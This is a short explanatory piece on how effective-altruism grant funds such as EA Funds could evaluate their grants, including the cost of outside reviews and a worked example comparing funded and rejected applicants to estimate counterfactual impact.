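In 2023, reviewers of EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund concluded that fully evaluating every grant would cost too much, and asked instead for a few more detailed examples of success. Such examples would help donors understand the work, but they would not show how many grants had failed. Other commenters suggested spending 2%, or between 2% and 8%, of a fund's money on outside evaluation. For the Long-Term Future Fund, 2% would have come to about $700,000 over its life. In 2021, the head of EA Funds floated the much cheaper idea of paying $2,000 for any review that was popular enough with forum users, whatever it concluded.

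Records of rejected applicants would be the most valuable and the hardest to collect. Suppose a fund compares 40 people who scored just above its bar with 40 who scored just below. Two years later, 16 of those it funded work in AI safety, and so do 12 of those it rejected. Counting only grantees would give 16 successes, but the comparison suggests that the money made the difference for about four people. With groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the fund would have to combine several years of applications. It would also need to ask whether the rejected applicants found money elsewhere, since some of the 12 may have succeeded because another funder supported them.

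Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey from the fund that turned them down. The fund could ask on the application form for permission to contact applicants later, and an outside researcher could publish the totals without naming anyone. The Transformative AI Fund could start with its first applicants, who will be much harder to trace in five years.
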